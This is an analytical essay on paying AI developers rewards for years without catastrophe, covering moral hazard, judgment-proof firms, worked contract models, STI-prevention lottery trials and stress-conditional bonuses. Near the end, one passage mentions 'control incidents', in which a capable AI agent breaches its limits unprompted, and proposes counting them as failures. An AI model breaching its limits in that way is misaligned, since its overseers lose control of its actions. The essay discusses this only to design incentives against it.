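# Rewarding AI developers and deployers when rare catastrophic failures do not occur

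## Why hidden risk-taking is hard to deter

A no-disaster reward is a payment owed whenever a set period ends without a specified disaster. The idea comes from contract economics, finance and the economics of accident law. It responds to the old problem that people and firms can often save money by accepting a small chance of a catastrophe they could never pay for. AI developers and deployers may be in that position. A developer that skips a precaution saves money immediately, and outsiders notice nothing. If the catastrophe does happen, most of the loss falls on other people.

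### Principals, agents and hidden conduct

Economists describe this situation in terms of a principal, who offers the reward, and an agent, whose hidden conduct the principal hopes to influence. The principal may be a state, an insurer or a company's shareholders. The agent may be a firm, one of its executives, or a business that deploys somebody else's AI model. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which the agent picks one of several actions. Each action costs the agent something and leads to the possible outcomes with certain probabilities. The principal sees the outcome but never the action, so payments have to depend on outcomes.

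Outcomes are imperfect evidence of what an agent did. In the survey's worked example, an action that takes 1 unit of effort is equally likely to lead to a middling or a good result, while an action that takes 2 units leads to the good result five times in six and the middling result otherwise. The middling result is three times as likely under the easier action, so it gives the principal some evidence that the agent chose that action, but not proof.

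Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe how much care the agent takes, so pay can depend only on what happens afterwards. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' lay account of the work behind that year's economics prize, lists two ingredients: the parties' interests conflict, and some actions cannot be measured. Motor insurance has both. If an insurer could see every careless act, it would cover true accidents in full and refuse to pay for those caused by recklessness. Because it cannot, it leaves the driver with part of the bill.

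Limited liability means that the agent's losses are capped, either by its wealth or by law. In the model of Dütting and colleagues, payments cannot be negative, so the worst the principal can do is withhold pay.

Hidden tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, is harder to deter than laziness because it usually improves results, whereas laziness worsens them on average and the principal eventually notices. *Risking Other People's Money*, by DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, models a manager who can gamble with the firm. The gamble adds an amount ρ to expected ordinary profit and brings a probability δ of a loss D. It destroys value whenever ρ is smaller than δD, yet in nearly every period the investors see only the extra profit. For example, a trader who sells insurance against a market crash collects premiums every year until the crash. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023)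 models safety protocols in a similar way. Unless a disaster occurs, an agent who neglects the protocols produces the same spread of results as one who follows them, so only a disaster reveals the neglect.

Real cases fit this pattern. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, recall that the panel investigating the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery faulted the company's executives for their leadership on process safety. They also recall that the chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board said BP's global management had known of problems with maintenance and spending well before the accident. So people inside the company had the information, but it came out only after the explosion. DeMarzo and colleagues remark that investors in the 2008 financial crisis could neither monitor nor understand what the managers of the failing firms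 were doing. The agent hiding the risk can also be a single employee. Williams quotes Matthew Taylor, a former Goldman Sachs trader convicted of wire fraud, who admitted that he had built up and concealed a trading position to improve his reputation and his bonus.

### The judgment-proof problem

Making an agent pay for harm afterwards deters hidden risk-taking only as far as the agent can pay. Within that limit, the agent has reason to weigh the harm in advance, so nobody needs to watch it.

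Lawyers call a party judgment proof when it cannot pay all it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects conduct before an accident. An injurer with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings $100,000 in liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, since it loses everything either way. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of the $100,000 accident by two percentage points. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $2,000 of expected harm, but it reduces the injurer's expected loss by only $600, so the injurer does not take it.

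The general version needs four symbols. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident (which falls as care rises), ℓ the harm, and y the injurer's assets. The efficient level of care minimises

x + p(x)ℓ,

which means taking care up to the point where one more dollar of it prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Consider an injurer who must pay whenever it causes harm and who is risk neutral, meaning that it counts a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 as a loss of $10. That injurer minimises x + p(x)y instead. When y is less than ℓ it stops too early. Care rises with assets, and an injurer whose assets are low enough takes no care at all.

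A second distortion affects the decision whether to engage in the activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, only because the utility itself can lose no more than $100 million. It may then also spend too little on running the plant safely.

The severity of the problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard, so proper care removes its liability rather than just making liability less likely. Shavell shows that this stronger incentive leads some injurers to take proper care even though their assets are less than the harm they could cause. He assumes, though, that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, which reworks his analysis, concludes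 that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. The negligence rule also works only if a court can establish afterward what the injurer did.

Insolvency and escaping detection both weaken deterrence, but insolvency caps the amount an injurer pays, while escaping detection lowers the chance that it pays anything. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan complain that writers have used "judgment proof" (unable to pay) and "disappearing defendant" (not caught) as synonyms, and propose to distinguish them.

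AI firms can run into both limits. For the largest developers, the worry is the size of the harm. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no single firm could cover a sufficiently large catastrophe, and cites an estimated $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and an estimated $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. A very rich company might conceivably pay for the hurricane, but none could pay for the pandemic. Small deployers can be judgment proof even against ordinary harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) observes that early-stage companies with limited funds often provide AI legal services, that such providers frequently limit their liability by contract, and that proving liability in an individual case often costs too much to be worth trying.

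### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its figures describe no real company. They stay the same throughout.

A hypothetical AI developer spends $200 million a year on a safeguard. Dropping it would raise the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguard is running, and the developer can lose at most $1 trillion.

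Dropping the safeguard adds $10 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $1 billion, to the expected harm each year. That is five times the safeguard's cost, so the developer ought to keep it. But the developer's own expected loss rises by only $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million, which is less than the $200 million it saves, so it drops the safeguard. The other $900 million of expected harm falls on everyone else.

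Larger damages would not help, because the developer would pay $1 trillion whether a court ordered it to pay $10 trillion or $50 trillion. Experience does not correct the decision either. After ten years without the safeguard, the developer has saved $2 billion and looks well run to anyone reading its accounts, and the chance that the missing safeguard has led to a catastrophe is still only about 1 in 1,000.

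A negligence rule might deter the developer in this example, under some conditions. Suppose the catastrophe had a yearly chance of 2 in 10,000 even with the safeguard in place, and the law counted dropping the safeguard as negligence. The developer would then owe nothing if the catastrophe happened despite the safeguard, but dropping it would create a 3 in 10,000 chance of losing its $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $300 million, which is more than the developer saves. But a court would have to find out, after a $10 trillion catastrophe, whether one particular safeguard had been running. The rule would also add almost no deterrence if the risk with the safeguard in place were close to zero.

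The example treats the developer as a single party that cares only about money. Many people who run such companies would presumably dread a catastrophe for other reasons, and some would keep the safeguard at a loss. Other pressures make firms less likely to keep it. Friedman points out that developers are in a race, and a firm that moves resources into safety may fall behind faster rivals, so the safeguard's price can understate what the firm gives up. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds the prospect of a government bailout, which caps the firm's losses still further, and the overconfidence common in a young industry. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) The $1 trillion also belongs mostly to the shareholders, while the executive who decides about the safeguard can lose a job and a personal fortune, which are worth far less.

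### Paying for the outcome

The developer can lose at most $1 trillion under any threat. A no-disaster reward gives the agent more to lose, because the principal promises a sum that the agent forfeits if the disaster happens. The principal doesn't need to see the safeguard or even know that it exists, as long as the parties can agree on whether the disaster has occurred. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* uses a basic form of this rule, in which the principal pays nothing if the disastrous side effects appear, the harshest payment possible under limited liability. But a careless agent will usually collect the reward too, so the sum must be very large when disasters are rare.

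This reward differs from other payments for safety, such as a prize for a safety invention. The developer in the example could win such a prize for a better safeguard and then decline to run it, because the prize depends only on the invention working.

A subsidy for safety spending pays for an input. If the principal could verify the safeguard itself, a subsidy would be a much better instrument, because $200 million a year would avert $1 billion of expected harm. Biais and colleagues make the same point about large risks in general, that pay would be simple to design if outsiders could observe prevention. Outsiders mostly cannot, so the subsidy goes to what they can observe, such as staff numbers or computing time booked to safety. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when only some parts of a job are easy to measure,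 strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect creativity. Proposals for AI safety tax incentives, two of which Trout lists, face the same difficulty.

Pay for passing an inspection depends on what the inspector finds during the inspection. An inspection can catch a missing safeguard before any harm is done, which a reward paid when no disaster occurs never does. But it works only if the inspector knows what to look for and the developer keeps the safeguard running afterward.

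Whether it is better to pay for safety inputs or to reward the absence of disaster depends largely on what the regulator and the developer each know. The closest analysis in accident law, Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compares the two systems on four considerations: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party can pay for the harm, whether it will be sued, and what each system costs to administer. In a formal companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. He concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. Paying for inputs has the same weakness as regulation, since someone has to decide in advance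 which inputs make AI safe. A no-disaster reward leaves that decision to the developer, as liability does, but is meant to avoid the problem of the developer being unable to pay for the harm.

### Who is paid, and who would pay

The reward could go to the developer as a firm, because it sets the budget for safeguards. It could instead go to the executive who approves a release or the engineer who knows that a warning system is off. It could also go to a deployer, such as a company that connects an AI model to a power grid or sells automated legal advice. These parties know different things and have different amounts to lose, and a reward to the firm may not reach the person who makes the decision.

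Biais and colleagues suggest that the principal, who would pay the reward, could be a financier, an insurance company or society at large. These parties have different incentives. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, investors bear the losses from a disaster, so they have their own reason to restrain the manager. In the invented example, shareholders gain $100 million a year, in expectation, when the developer drops the safeguard, so they have no financial reason to reward an executive for keeping it. An insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover, which may be a small part of the $10 trillion. The remaining $900 million a year of expected harm falls on the public, so the state has the clearest reason to pay for preventing it.

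## Why a reward for an uneventful year must be so large

A no-disaster reward deters carelessness because a careless agent is more likely to lose it. If carelessness adds one in 10,000 to the chance of disaster, it lowers the agent's expected payout by only one ten-thousandth of the reward. The reward must therefore be more than 10,000 times the money the agent saves by being careless.

### The basic condition

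Let c be the amount the agent saves by being careless, and Δ the resulting rise in the probability of disaster. Let S be the agent's stake, meaning everything it would lose in a disaster, including any reward it would forfeit. A risk-neutral agent takes care if

Δ × S ≥ c, or in other words S ≥ c/Δ.

In the invented example, the developer saves $200 million a year by dropping a safeguard, which raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. For keeping the safeguard to be worthwhile, the developer must stand to lose at least $2 trillion in a catastrophe. It already has $1 trillion of its own to lose, so the reward must be at least $1 trillion.

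Suppose a state promises that sum for every year without a catastrophe, and the yearly chance of catastrophe with the safeguard is 2 in 10,000. The state then pays a careful developer in 9,998 years out of 10,000 and a careless one in 9,997. All of the deterrence comes from that one-year difference. The state can expect to pay just under $1 trillion a year to prevent $1 billion a year of expected harm.

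Most of the $1 trillion payment is a transfer from taxpayers to the developer's shareholders, so it overstates the cost to society. Economists call what an agent receives beyond its costs and what it could earn elsewhere "rent", and nearly the whole payment is rent, since the safeguard costs only $200 million. But taxes cost money to collect, and they discourage work and investment. Keeping the safeguard brings a net gain of $800 million a year, or 0.08 percent of the payment. The scheme therefore does more harm than good if raising and paying out the money wastes more than eight cents per hundred dollars.

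Only some safeguards need a reward. If the safeguard lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 5,000 or more, the $1 trillion the developer itself stands to lose would be enough to make it worth keeping. If it lowered the chance by less than 1 in 50,000, it would cost more than the harm it prevents and should not be used. Between those limits, the necessary reward rises from nothing to $9 trillion as the safeguard becomes less effective, so the largest rewards go to safeguards that are barely worth their cost.

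The more the agent keeps after a disaster, the larger the reward must be. If the developer expects a bailout worth $300 billion, it has only $700 billion of its own to lose, and the reward must rise to $1.3 trillion. *Risk Choices and Compensation Design* (Carey and Sun, 2013) studies how shareholders should pay managers who can take hidden tail risks. It assumes that managers receive some minimum pay even after the worst result, partly because bankers often collected large bonuses after disastrous performance in the 2008 crisis.

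The principal also has to know roughly how much money carelessness saves and how much danger it adds. If the safeguard actually lowers the risk by only 1 in 20,000, the developer needs a stake of $4 trillion, so the $1 trillion reward doesn't change its decision but still costs the state almost the full sum every year. A smaller reward would have some effect on a developer choosing among many precautions. A $100 billion reward would raise the most it would spend on a safeguard that lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 from $100 million to $110 million. That is still a large reward for changing decisions only about safeguards that cost between those two amounts. Carey and Sun find in simulations that small changes in the available projects can greatly alter the best pay contract, and they doubt that boards of directors know enough to design one reliably.

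### When the agent must also be paid for ordinary work

So far the reward has been considered separately from the rest of the agent's pay. Most agents also need a reason to work hard and report honestly, and in the one-period model of DeMarzo and colleagues, this need makes it even more expensive to prevent a gamble.

An owner hires a manager to run one project for one period. The model measures money in units of a successful project's output, and has five quantities:

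- μ is the chance that the project, run safely, produces 1. Otherwise it produces 0.
- ρ is the amount by which a hidden gamble raises the chance of producing 1.
- δ is the chance that the gamble ends in disaster.
- D is the loss in a disaster.
- λ is what the manager gains privately from each unit of output that he diverts.

If the manager gambles, the project produces 1 with probability μ + ρ, loses D with probability δ, and produces 0 the rest of the time. The owner sees only what the manager reports, not the choice of project or the true output. In *Risking Other People's Money (1)*, lecture slides that derive the result, Vikander (2023) points out that the argument doesn't depend on the manager being able to divert money. A manager who could shirk would pose the same problem, because in both cases the owner has to pay more for a good result than for a poor one.

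The owner sets three payments: w(1) when the manager reports 1, w(0) when he reports 0, and nothing after a disaster. A manager whose project has produced 1 can report 0, collect w(0) and keep λ. To make honesty worthwhile, the owner must set

w(1) ≥ w(0) + λ.

The manager must also prefer the safe project. Gambling makes him more likely to collect w(1), by ρ, and less likely to collect w(0), by ρ + δ. He plays safe if

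(ρ + δ) × w(0) ≥ ρ × w(1).

Subtracting ρ × w(0) from both sides gives

δ × w(0) ≥ ρ × [w(1) − w(0)].

This is the basic condition again, with the chance of disaster times the pay the manager would lose on the left and what he gains by gambling on the right. He stays honest only if the two payments differ by at least λ, so w(0) must be at least λρ/δ.

Zero output is the only result that is more likely under the safe project than under the gamble, so it is the only result the owner can reward to make safety attractive. But a dishonest manager also reports zero, so if the owner raises the pay for zero, the owner must also raise the pay for success by the same amount to keep the manager honest. The higher pay for success makes gambling more tempting, so the owner must raise the pay for zero again.

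If λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and δ = 0.001, the manager can keep a tenth of what he diverts, and the gamble adds two percentage points to the chance of success and one chance in a thousand of disaster. Each round of increases is about 95 percent as large as the one before, and together they raise w(0) to 2, twice what the project produces when it succeeds. The manager receives at least that much whenever there is no disaster.

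### Why the owner may tolerate the gamble

With the safe project, the manager's expected pay is λρ/δ + λμ. An owner who gives up on preventing the gamble needs to pay only λ for success and nothing for zero, which comes to λ(μ + ρ) in expectation. Preventing the gamble therefore adds

λρ(1 − δ)/δ

to the manager's pay. It saves the owner δD − ρ, which is the expected loss from disasters minus the extra ordinary profit. If the added pay is greater than the saving, the owner does better to let the manager gamble.

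With the same figures, the gamble loses money on average once D exceeds 20. But preventing it adds 1.998 to the manager's pay, so the owner will pay for prevention only once D exceeds about 2,018. If D is between those two figures, a fully informed owner would expect the manager to gamble and would still choose not to stop it.

Rarity widens this range quickly. The following figures keep λ and ρ the same and change only the chance of disaster:

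| Chance of disaster (δ) | Least pay for zero output | Gamble destroys value once D exceeds | Owner pays to prevent it once D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 2 | about 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 20 | about 2,018 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 200 | about 200,180 |

When a disaster becomes ten times rarer, the owner's expected loss from a disaster of a given size falls to a tenth, and the manager's pay must be roughly ten times higher to prevent the gamble. The disaster must therefore be about a hundred times larger before the owner will pay to prevent it, but only ten times larger before the gamble is wasteful.

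These figures assume that the gamble is equally profitable however rare the disaster is. That is reasonable if the gamble is to skip a safeguard whose running cost doesn't depend on the risk it averts. It is less reasonable for a trader who sells insurance against market crashes, because buyers pay less to insure against rarer crashes. If ρ fell in proportion to δ, the manager's minimum pay would not change. Preventing a gamble becomes more expensive as the ratio of its gain to the chance of disaster rises, so rarity matters only if it raises that ratio.

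The threshold of 2,018 also depends on the owner having to run the project. In the example, safety requires paying the manager at least 2, but the project never produces more than 1, so an owner who could refuse the project would not run it on those terms. DeMarzo and colleagues also say that when δ is small, the principal prefers either the gamble or no project at all. Vikander likewise assumes that the owner hires the manager only if she expects a profit.

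Suppose μ is 0.5. An owner who tolerates the gamble expects to earn 0.468 − 0.001 × D, so she runs the project if D is below 468 and abandons it if D is higher. She never pays for safety, because the safe project would lose her 1.55 after she paid the manager. If she abandons the project, society loses the 0.5 it would have been worth if run safely. With these values of μ, λ and ρ, the owner can profit from the safe project only if the gamble's chance of disaster is above about 1 in 225.

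If the manager were rich enough, the owner could avoid this difficulty by selling him the project, so that he would bear the losses from disasters as well as keep the profits. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, note that limited liability rules out this sale, and with it the best possible outcome. DeMarzo and colleagues also show that the expected cost falls sharply if the owner can tell afterward when a disaster could have struck and pays the bonus only in those cases.

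The owner can also try to reduce the manager's gain from gambling. Carey and Sun find that capping the manager's pay once profit reaches a certain level can discourage tail risk where ordinary shares would not, depending on how profits vary in years without a disaster. The cap limits what the manager gains from the gamble, but it also limits what he gains from working hard, so the owner has to give him a larger share of profits below the cap to keep him working.

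### Shareholders and the public as principal

If shareholders are the principal, D includes only the losses they bear. In the invented example, those losses are too small to give shareholders any reason to reward an executive for keeping the safeguard.

Suppose instead that shareholders could lose $3 trillion. The gamble would then cost them $300 million a year in expectation, so they would gain $100 million by preventing it. Suppose also that the executive in charge receives a bonus of 1 percent of any saving, which here is $2 million. The executive gains much less from the gamble than the company does, so a smaller stake is enough, but it must still be 10,000 times $2 million, or $20 billion. Few executives have anything close to that at risk, so shareholders would have to promise most of it every year to gain $100 million. Carey and Sun avoid this case by assuming that shareholders always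 gain enough from avoiding tail risk to want to pay for it.

The public counts all of the harm, so it will want to prevent some gambles that shareholders would accept. Suppose that, in the model with δ at 1 in 1,000 and a project that has to run, a disaster costs 5,000, of which shareholders bear 500. Shareholders would tolerate the gamble, because 500 is well below the threshold of 2,018. A public that bore the full 5,000 and paid the manager would want to prevent it.

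The public may also view the payment differently from shareholders, who count every dollar paid to a manager as a loss. A government that cares equally about the manager and the taxpayer counts only the waste in raising the money. If a fifth of each dollar were wasted, the government would want to prevent the gamble once D exceeded about 420.

None of this justifies the $1 trillion reward. A government that treats the payment as a loss would offer it only if avoiding the catastrophe were worth more than $10 quadrillion, since the safeguard prevents one catastrophe in 10,000 years. Some people would value avoiding human extinction at more than that, but spending $1 trillion a year on something else might lower the risk by more than 1 in 10,000. A government can also forbid the activity, just as the owner in the model can abandon the project.

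### Trials of paying for a negative test

In theory, paying for the absence of a bad outcome should cost much less when the outcome is common. Researchers in several African countries have run trials that come close to testing this by paying people who tested negative for sexually transmitted infections. They could not observe participants' sexual behavior, so they paid for the absence of one of its consequences.

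In *Incentivising safe sex* (2012), de Walque, Dow and colleagues enrolled 2,399 people, mostly aged 18 to 30, in ten villages in rural Tanzania and randomly assigned some to receive payments. Everyone was tested for sexually transmitted infections every four months for a year, with free treatment for anyone who tested positive. One group could earn about $10 for each round of negative results, and another about $20. According to *Evolving Strategies, Opportunistic Implementation*, an interview study from the same project, the researchers set these amounts after holding focus groups in nearby villages. They wanted the payments to be large enough to matter without being coercive or too expensive to extend to more people.

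After a year, the four curable infections in the tests were significantly less common in the $20 group than among people who received no payment, but there was no such reduction in the $10 group. That fits the basic condition, under which a stake that is too small may change nothing. But the result is fragile, because there is no measurable effect when the two paid groups are combined. De Walque and colleagues called for a larger trial to settle the size of both the effect and the payment.

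*Incentivizing Safer Sexual Behavior* (Björkman Nyqvist, Corno and colleagues, 2018) describes a lottery trial in Lesotho that followed 3,029 people aged 18 to 32 for two years. Every four months, people in the two lottery groups received a ticket if they tested negative for syphilis and trichomoniasis. The prize was $50 in one group and $100 in the other. Few tickets won, so a ticket was worth only $3.30 or $6.60 on average. The prizes were still large for the participants, since men in informal work in Lesotho earned about $23.50 a month and women about $13.50.

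New HIV infections were 21.4 percent lower in the lottery groups than in the control group, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. The reduction was 28 percent with the $100 prize and 14 percent with the $50 prize. Only the $100 result was statistically significant on its own, and the two prize groups did not differ significantly from each other. In the year after the lottery ended, HIV spread at similar rates in all the groups.

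Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues suggest that a lottery might work better than a certain payment of the same average value because people tend to overestimate small chances of winning and because lotteries appeal most to people who like taking risks. In the control group, participants who had preferred gambles in a survey were more than twice as likely to catch HIV as the others, but in the lottery groups this difference disappeared. The trial had no group that received certain payments, so it could not test the explanation directly. A lottery would not save the principal any money if the company were risk-neutral. If the state drew the developer's name in only one year out of ten, the prize would have to be $10 trillion.

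A later lottery had no detectable effect. *Effects of a Lottery Incentive on STI/HIV Incidence Among Female Sex Workers* (Balampama, de Walque and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that enrolled 2,206 women in Dar es Salaam. Each week the researchers drew ten names from the lottery group, and each woman drawn could win about $50 by testing negative. After about three years, 16.8 percent of the lottery group had newly caught HIV or genital herpes, compared with 17.3 percent of the control group.

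The prize was probably too small. The lottery was worth an average of about 1,000 Tanzanian shillings a week to each woman. The median client paid 15,000 shillings without a condom and 10,000 with one, so agreeing to go without a condom once could bring in five times the week's expected prize. Of the women who came for their test, 98 percent were negative and collected the money, but the program had no visible effect on behavior. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers lost contact with 49 percent of the participants. When they allowed for the possibility that the missing women differed from the rest, they could not rule out a substantial benefit.

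Results from other trials are similarly mixed. In Malawi, a reward for remaining HIV negative had no effect on risky behavior after a year, and *The dollars and sense of economic incentives to modify HIV-related behaviours* reports that men took more sexual risks in the week after they received the money. Balampama and colleagues report that in Eswatini, a lottery combined with payments for attending school reduced new HIV infections among girls and young women by 37.8 percent. They add that lotteries have worked in some places, including Lesotho, but had limited effects in other trials that ran them without a program to change behavior.

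The trials suggest that rewards for a good result can change hidden behavior when they are large enough compared with what people give up. They give much less reason to expect the same from a reward for avoiding a catastrophe. About 12 percent of the control group in Lesotho caught HIV within two years, so safer behavior could lower a person's risk of infection by whole percentage points. If a precaution lowers the risk of losing a reward by ten percentage points, the agent needs a stake ten times the cost of the precaution. If it lowers that risk by 1 in 10,000, the agent needs a stake 10,000 times the cost. Prizes in the Lesotho trial cost an estimated $882 for each HIV infection prevented, or $3,324 including tests and administration. By the same measure, the reward in the invented example would cost $10 quadrillion for each catastrophe prevented.

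The participants also had their own reasons to avoid infection, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. The Lesotho trial gave participants repeated chances to respond to the reward, since anyone who tested positive received treatment and could win a prize four months later. The researchers rewarded negative tests for curable infections, which were easy to detect and often occurred in the same people as HIV. A principal who wanted to copy that design for AI would need a common, measurable event that reliably went along with the risk of catastrophe.

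Catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to run a similar trial on them. The Dar es Salaam researchers counted HIV and herpes infections together because they expected too few HIV infections to study alone, and only 1.5 percent of the women they retested had caught HIV. Suppose a reward lowered a company's yearly chance of catastrophe from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 390,000 company-years with the reward, and as many without it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

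## Paying only those who came through a real test

The principal could wait for an event that careless agents tend not to survive, then pay only the agents that survive it, rather than paying for every year without a catastrophe.

### Oil spills and earthquakes

DeMarzo and colleagues contrast oil spills with earthquakes. A year without a spill is weak evidence that an oil company took proper precautions, because the company may have been lucky. A building still standing after an earthquake is much better evidence that its builder did not cut corners. They make the same point about a bank that survives a financial crisis while other banks fail.

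The builder and the oil company differ in what outsiders can see when nothing goes wrong. Seismographs record the shaking whether or not any building falls, so everyone knows when the builder's work was tested. An oil well is tested when the pressure rises and only a working valve prevents a spill, but if the valve holds, people outside the company may never learn of the danger. If the pressure readings went straight to a regulator, the oil company would be in much the same position as the builder.

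A stress-conditional reward depends on such records. The principal pays it only if a recognised stress occurred and the agent came through unharmed.

### A huge bonus at a small expected cost

The model of the owner and the manager shows how much this saves. The manager's hidden gamble raises the chance of success by ρ but loses D with probability δ, and he keeps λ of each unit of output he diverts. Vikander (2022), in *Risking Other People's Money (2)*, analyzes a version in which the owner can also see whether the period was good or bad. A period is bad with probability δ, in which case the safe project produces 0 and the gamble loses D. In a good period, either project can produce 1 or 0, with 1 more likely under the gamble.

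The owner pays λ when the manager reports success, nothing when he reports zero in a good period, and a bonus b when he reports zero in a bad period. A manager who plays safe expects μλ + δb, where μ is the safe project's chance of success. One who gambles expects (μ + ρ)λ, since he never collects the bonus. He plays safe if

δb ≥ λρ, or in other words b ≥ λρ/δ.

The smallest sufficient bonus is still λρ/δ, the sum the owner previously had to pay for every zero. But now she pays it only in bad periods, so its expected cost is δ × λρ/δ = λρ, which does not depend on the chance of disaster. A rarer disaster requires a larger bonus, but the owner pays it proportionally less often.

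Under the new contract, raising one kind of pay also no longer requires raising the other. A zero in a good period now earns the manager nothing, so he gains only λ by diverting the output, the same amount he would have received for reporting it.

The manager's total expected pay is λ(μ + ρ), the same as if the owner tolerated the gamble. Preventing the gamble therefore adds nothing to what the owner expects to pay him, and it saves her δD − ρ, which is positive whenever the gamble destroys value. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that in this one-period model the owner should always prevent it. With the earlier figures (λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.02, δ = 0.001 and μ = 0.5), the bonus is 2 but adds only 0.002 to the manager's expected pay. The safe project now earns the owner 0.448, whereas it lost her 1.55 under the old contract.

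In the invented example, suppose the developer's $200 million safeguard matters only during one recognisable kind of stress, which occurs in one year out of 10,000. The developer always comes through that stress if it has the safeguard and always causes the $10 trillion catastrophe if it doesn't. The state still has to promise $1 trillion, but it pays only in the year of the stress, so its expected cost is $100 million a year instead of almost $1 trillion. Keeping the safeguard is worth a net $800 million a year, so the scheme does more good than harm unless the state wastes more than eight dollars for every dollar it pays out.

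The result is weaker when the relationship lasts for many periods. The manager then already stands to lose his expected future pay, so the bonus only has to make up the difference between that and λρ/δ. But after poor results, the owner has to cut the manager's expected future pay to keep him from shirking, and the chance of a large bonus counts as pay. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a manager whose results are bad enough loses his eligibility for the bonus and starts gambling again. An AI developer close to bankruptcy might pose the same problem.

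### What counts as a stress, and as coming through it

The state and the developer must define a stress in advance, in a way that lets them recognise one even when nobody fails. Suppose the definition is too loose and covers ten equally rare kinds of event, only one of which would have exposed the missing safeguard. The state then pays ten times as often, and its expected cost rises to $1 billion a year, as much as the harm the safeguard prevents. With $1 trillion at stake, the developer would also have reason to call ordinary problems a stress, and the state would have reason to deny a real one.

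The definition of survival can cause as much trouble. The insurer American International Group awarded about $165 million in retention bonuses just after the US government bailed it out. In *Some Corporate Crises Require Big Executive Bonuses*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, DeMarzo says the size of the bonuses may have been justified, but the company should have paid them only once it had fully recovered. A principal should not reward a firm for coming through the stress if taxpayers had to rescue it.

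Unlike a builder, who cannot cause an earthquake, an AI developer might be able to cause its own stress. It could prepare its model to resist a new attack method, leak the method and collect $1 trillion. Even raising the yearly chance of a stress from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would be worth another $100 million a year to a careful developer. The contract should therefore cover only stresses that come from outside. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, says that guidance three US agencies published in October 2026 separates actions directed by an adversary from "control incidents", in which a highly capable AI agent breaches its limits without being told to. A contract could use the same distinction, treating an outside attack as a stress and a control incident as a failure.

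So far, the stress has separated careful developers from careless ones perfectly. A real one would not. Let s be the yearly chance of a stress, a the chance that a careful agent comes through it, and f the amount by which carelessness raises the chance of failing. Let G be the gap between what the agent saves by being careless and what it already expects to lose, which is $100 million in the invented example. The reward R must satisfy

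s × f × R ≥ G.

A careful agent collects R with probability s × a, so the principal's expected yearly cost is at least

G × a/f.

The cost now depends on how well the stress separates careful agents from careless ones, and no longer on how often the stress occurs. Suppose a stress occurs once in 1,000 years, and careful developers fail it 10% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. Carelessness still adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, and the reward is still $1 trillion, but the state now expects to pay $900 million a year.

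The agent must also believe that the principal will be able to pay. If it thinks there is only an even chance of payment, the reward has to double. But when many developers face the same stress, their payments fall due together, and ten developers that all came through it would be owed $10 trillion in a single year. Insurers face a similar problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that spreading policies over many customers does not by itself remove the danger of ruin from a shock that hits them all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses catastrophe bonds, which let insurers pass some of this risk to investors, but it says that someone must first measure the risk, which is costly, and that AI companies know far more about it than the market does. Keeping the money ready would also be expensive. If investors wanted just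 1 percent a year for committing $1 trillion, the state would pay them $10 billion a year, a hundred times the expected reward.

### Betting on rivals' failure

DeMarzo and colleagues suggest paying the manager's bonus in put options on companies that a disaster would probably ruin, so that nobody has to declare that a disaster has occurred. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If a rival's shares trade at $100, the right to sell a million of them at $20 is worth little. If a disaster cuts the price to $1, that right is worth $19 million. The manager collects the money only if his own company is still in good shape.

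Vikander relates the proposal to relative performance pay, which rewards people for doing better than their rivals. Such pay can protect managers from risks that nobody in the industry controls, and a comparison with rivals is sometimes more informative than a company's own results.

DeMarzo and colleagues acknowledge that the options give a manager a reason to bring competitors down. Among AI developers, this incentive would be dangerous even without sabotage. An engineer who finds a flaw in software that several developers use would normally warn the others, but an executive who holds options on those companies would lose money by passing the warning on. The options could also pay out without a disaster, if a company's better product drove a rival's shares below $20. And when a developer is one division of a much larger company, a disaster there may not lower the company's share price enough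 for the options to pay out.

*On the Economics of Crisis Contracts* (Aptus, Britz and Gersbach, 2014) studies nearly the opposite arrangement, in which bank managers must pay a set share of their past earnings into public rescue funds when a crisis occurs. This raises money when the public needs it and gives each manager a reason to want other banks to be safe. But careful managers pay along with careless ones, so a manager's own caution helps him only as far as it makes a crisis less likely.

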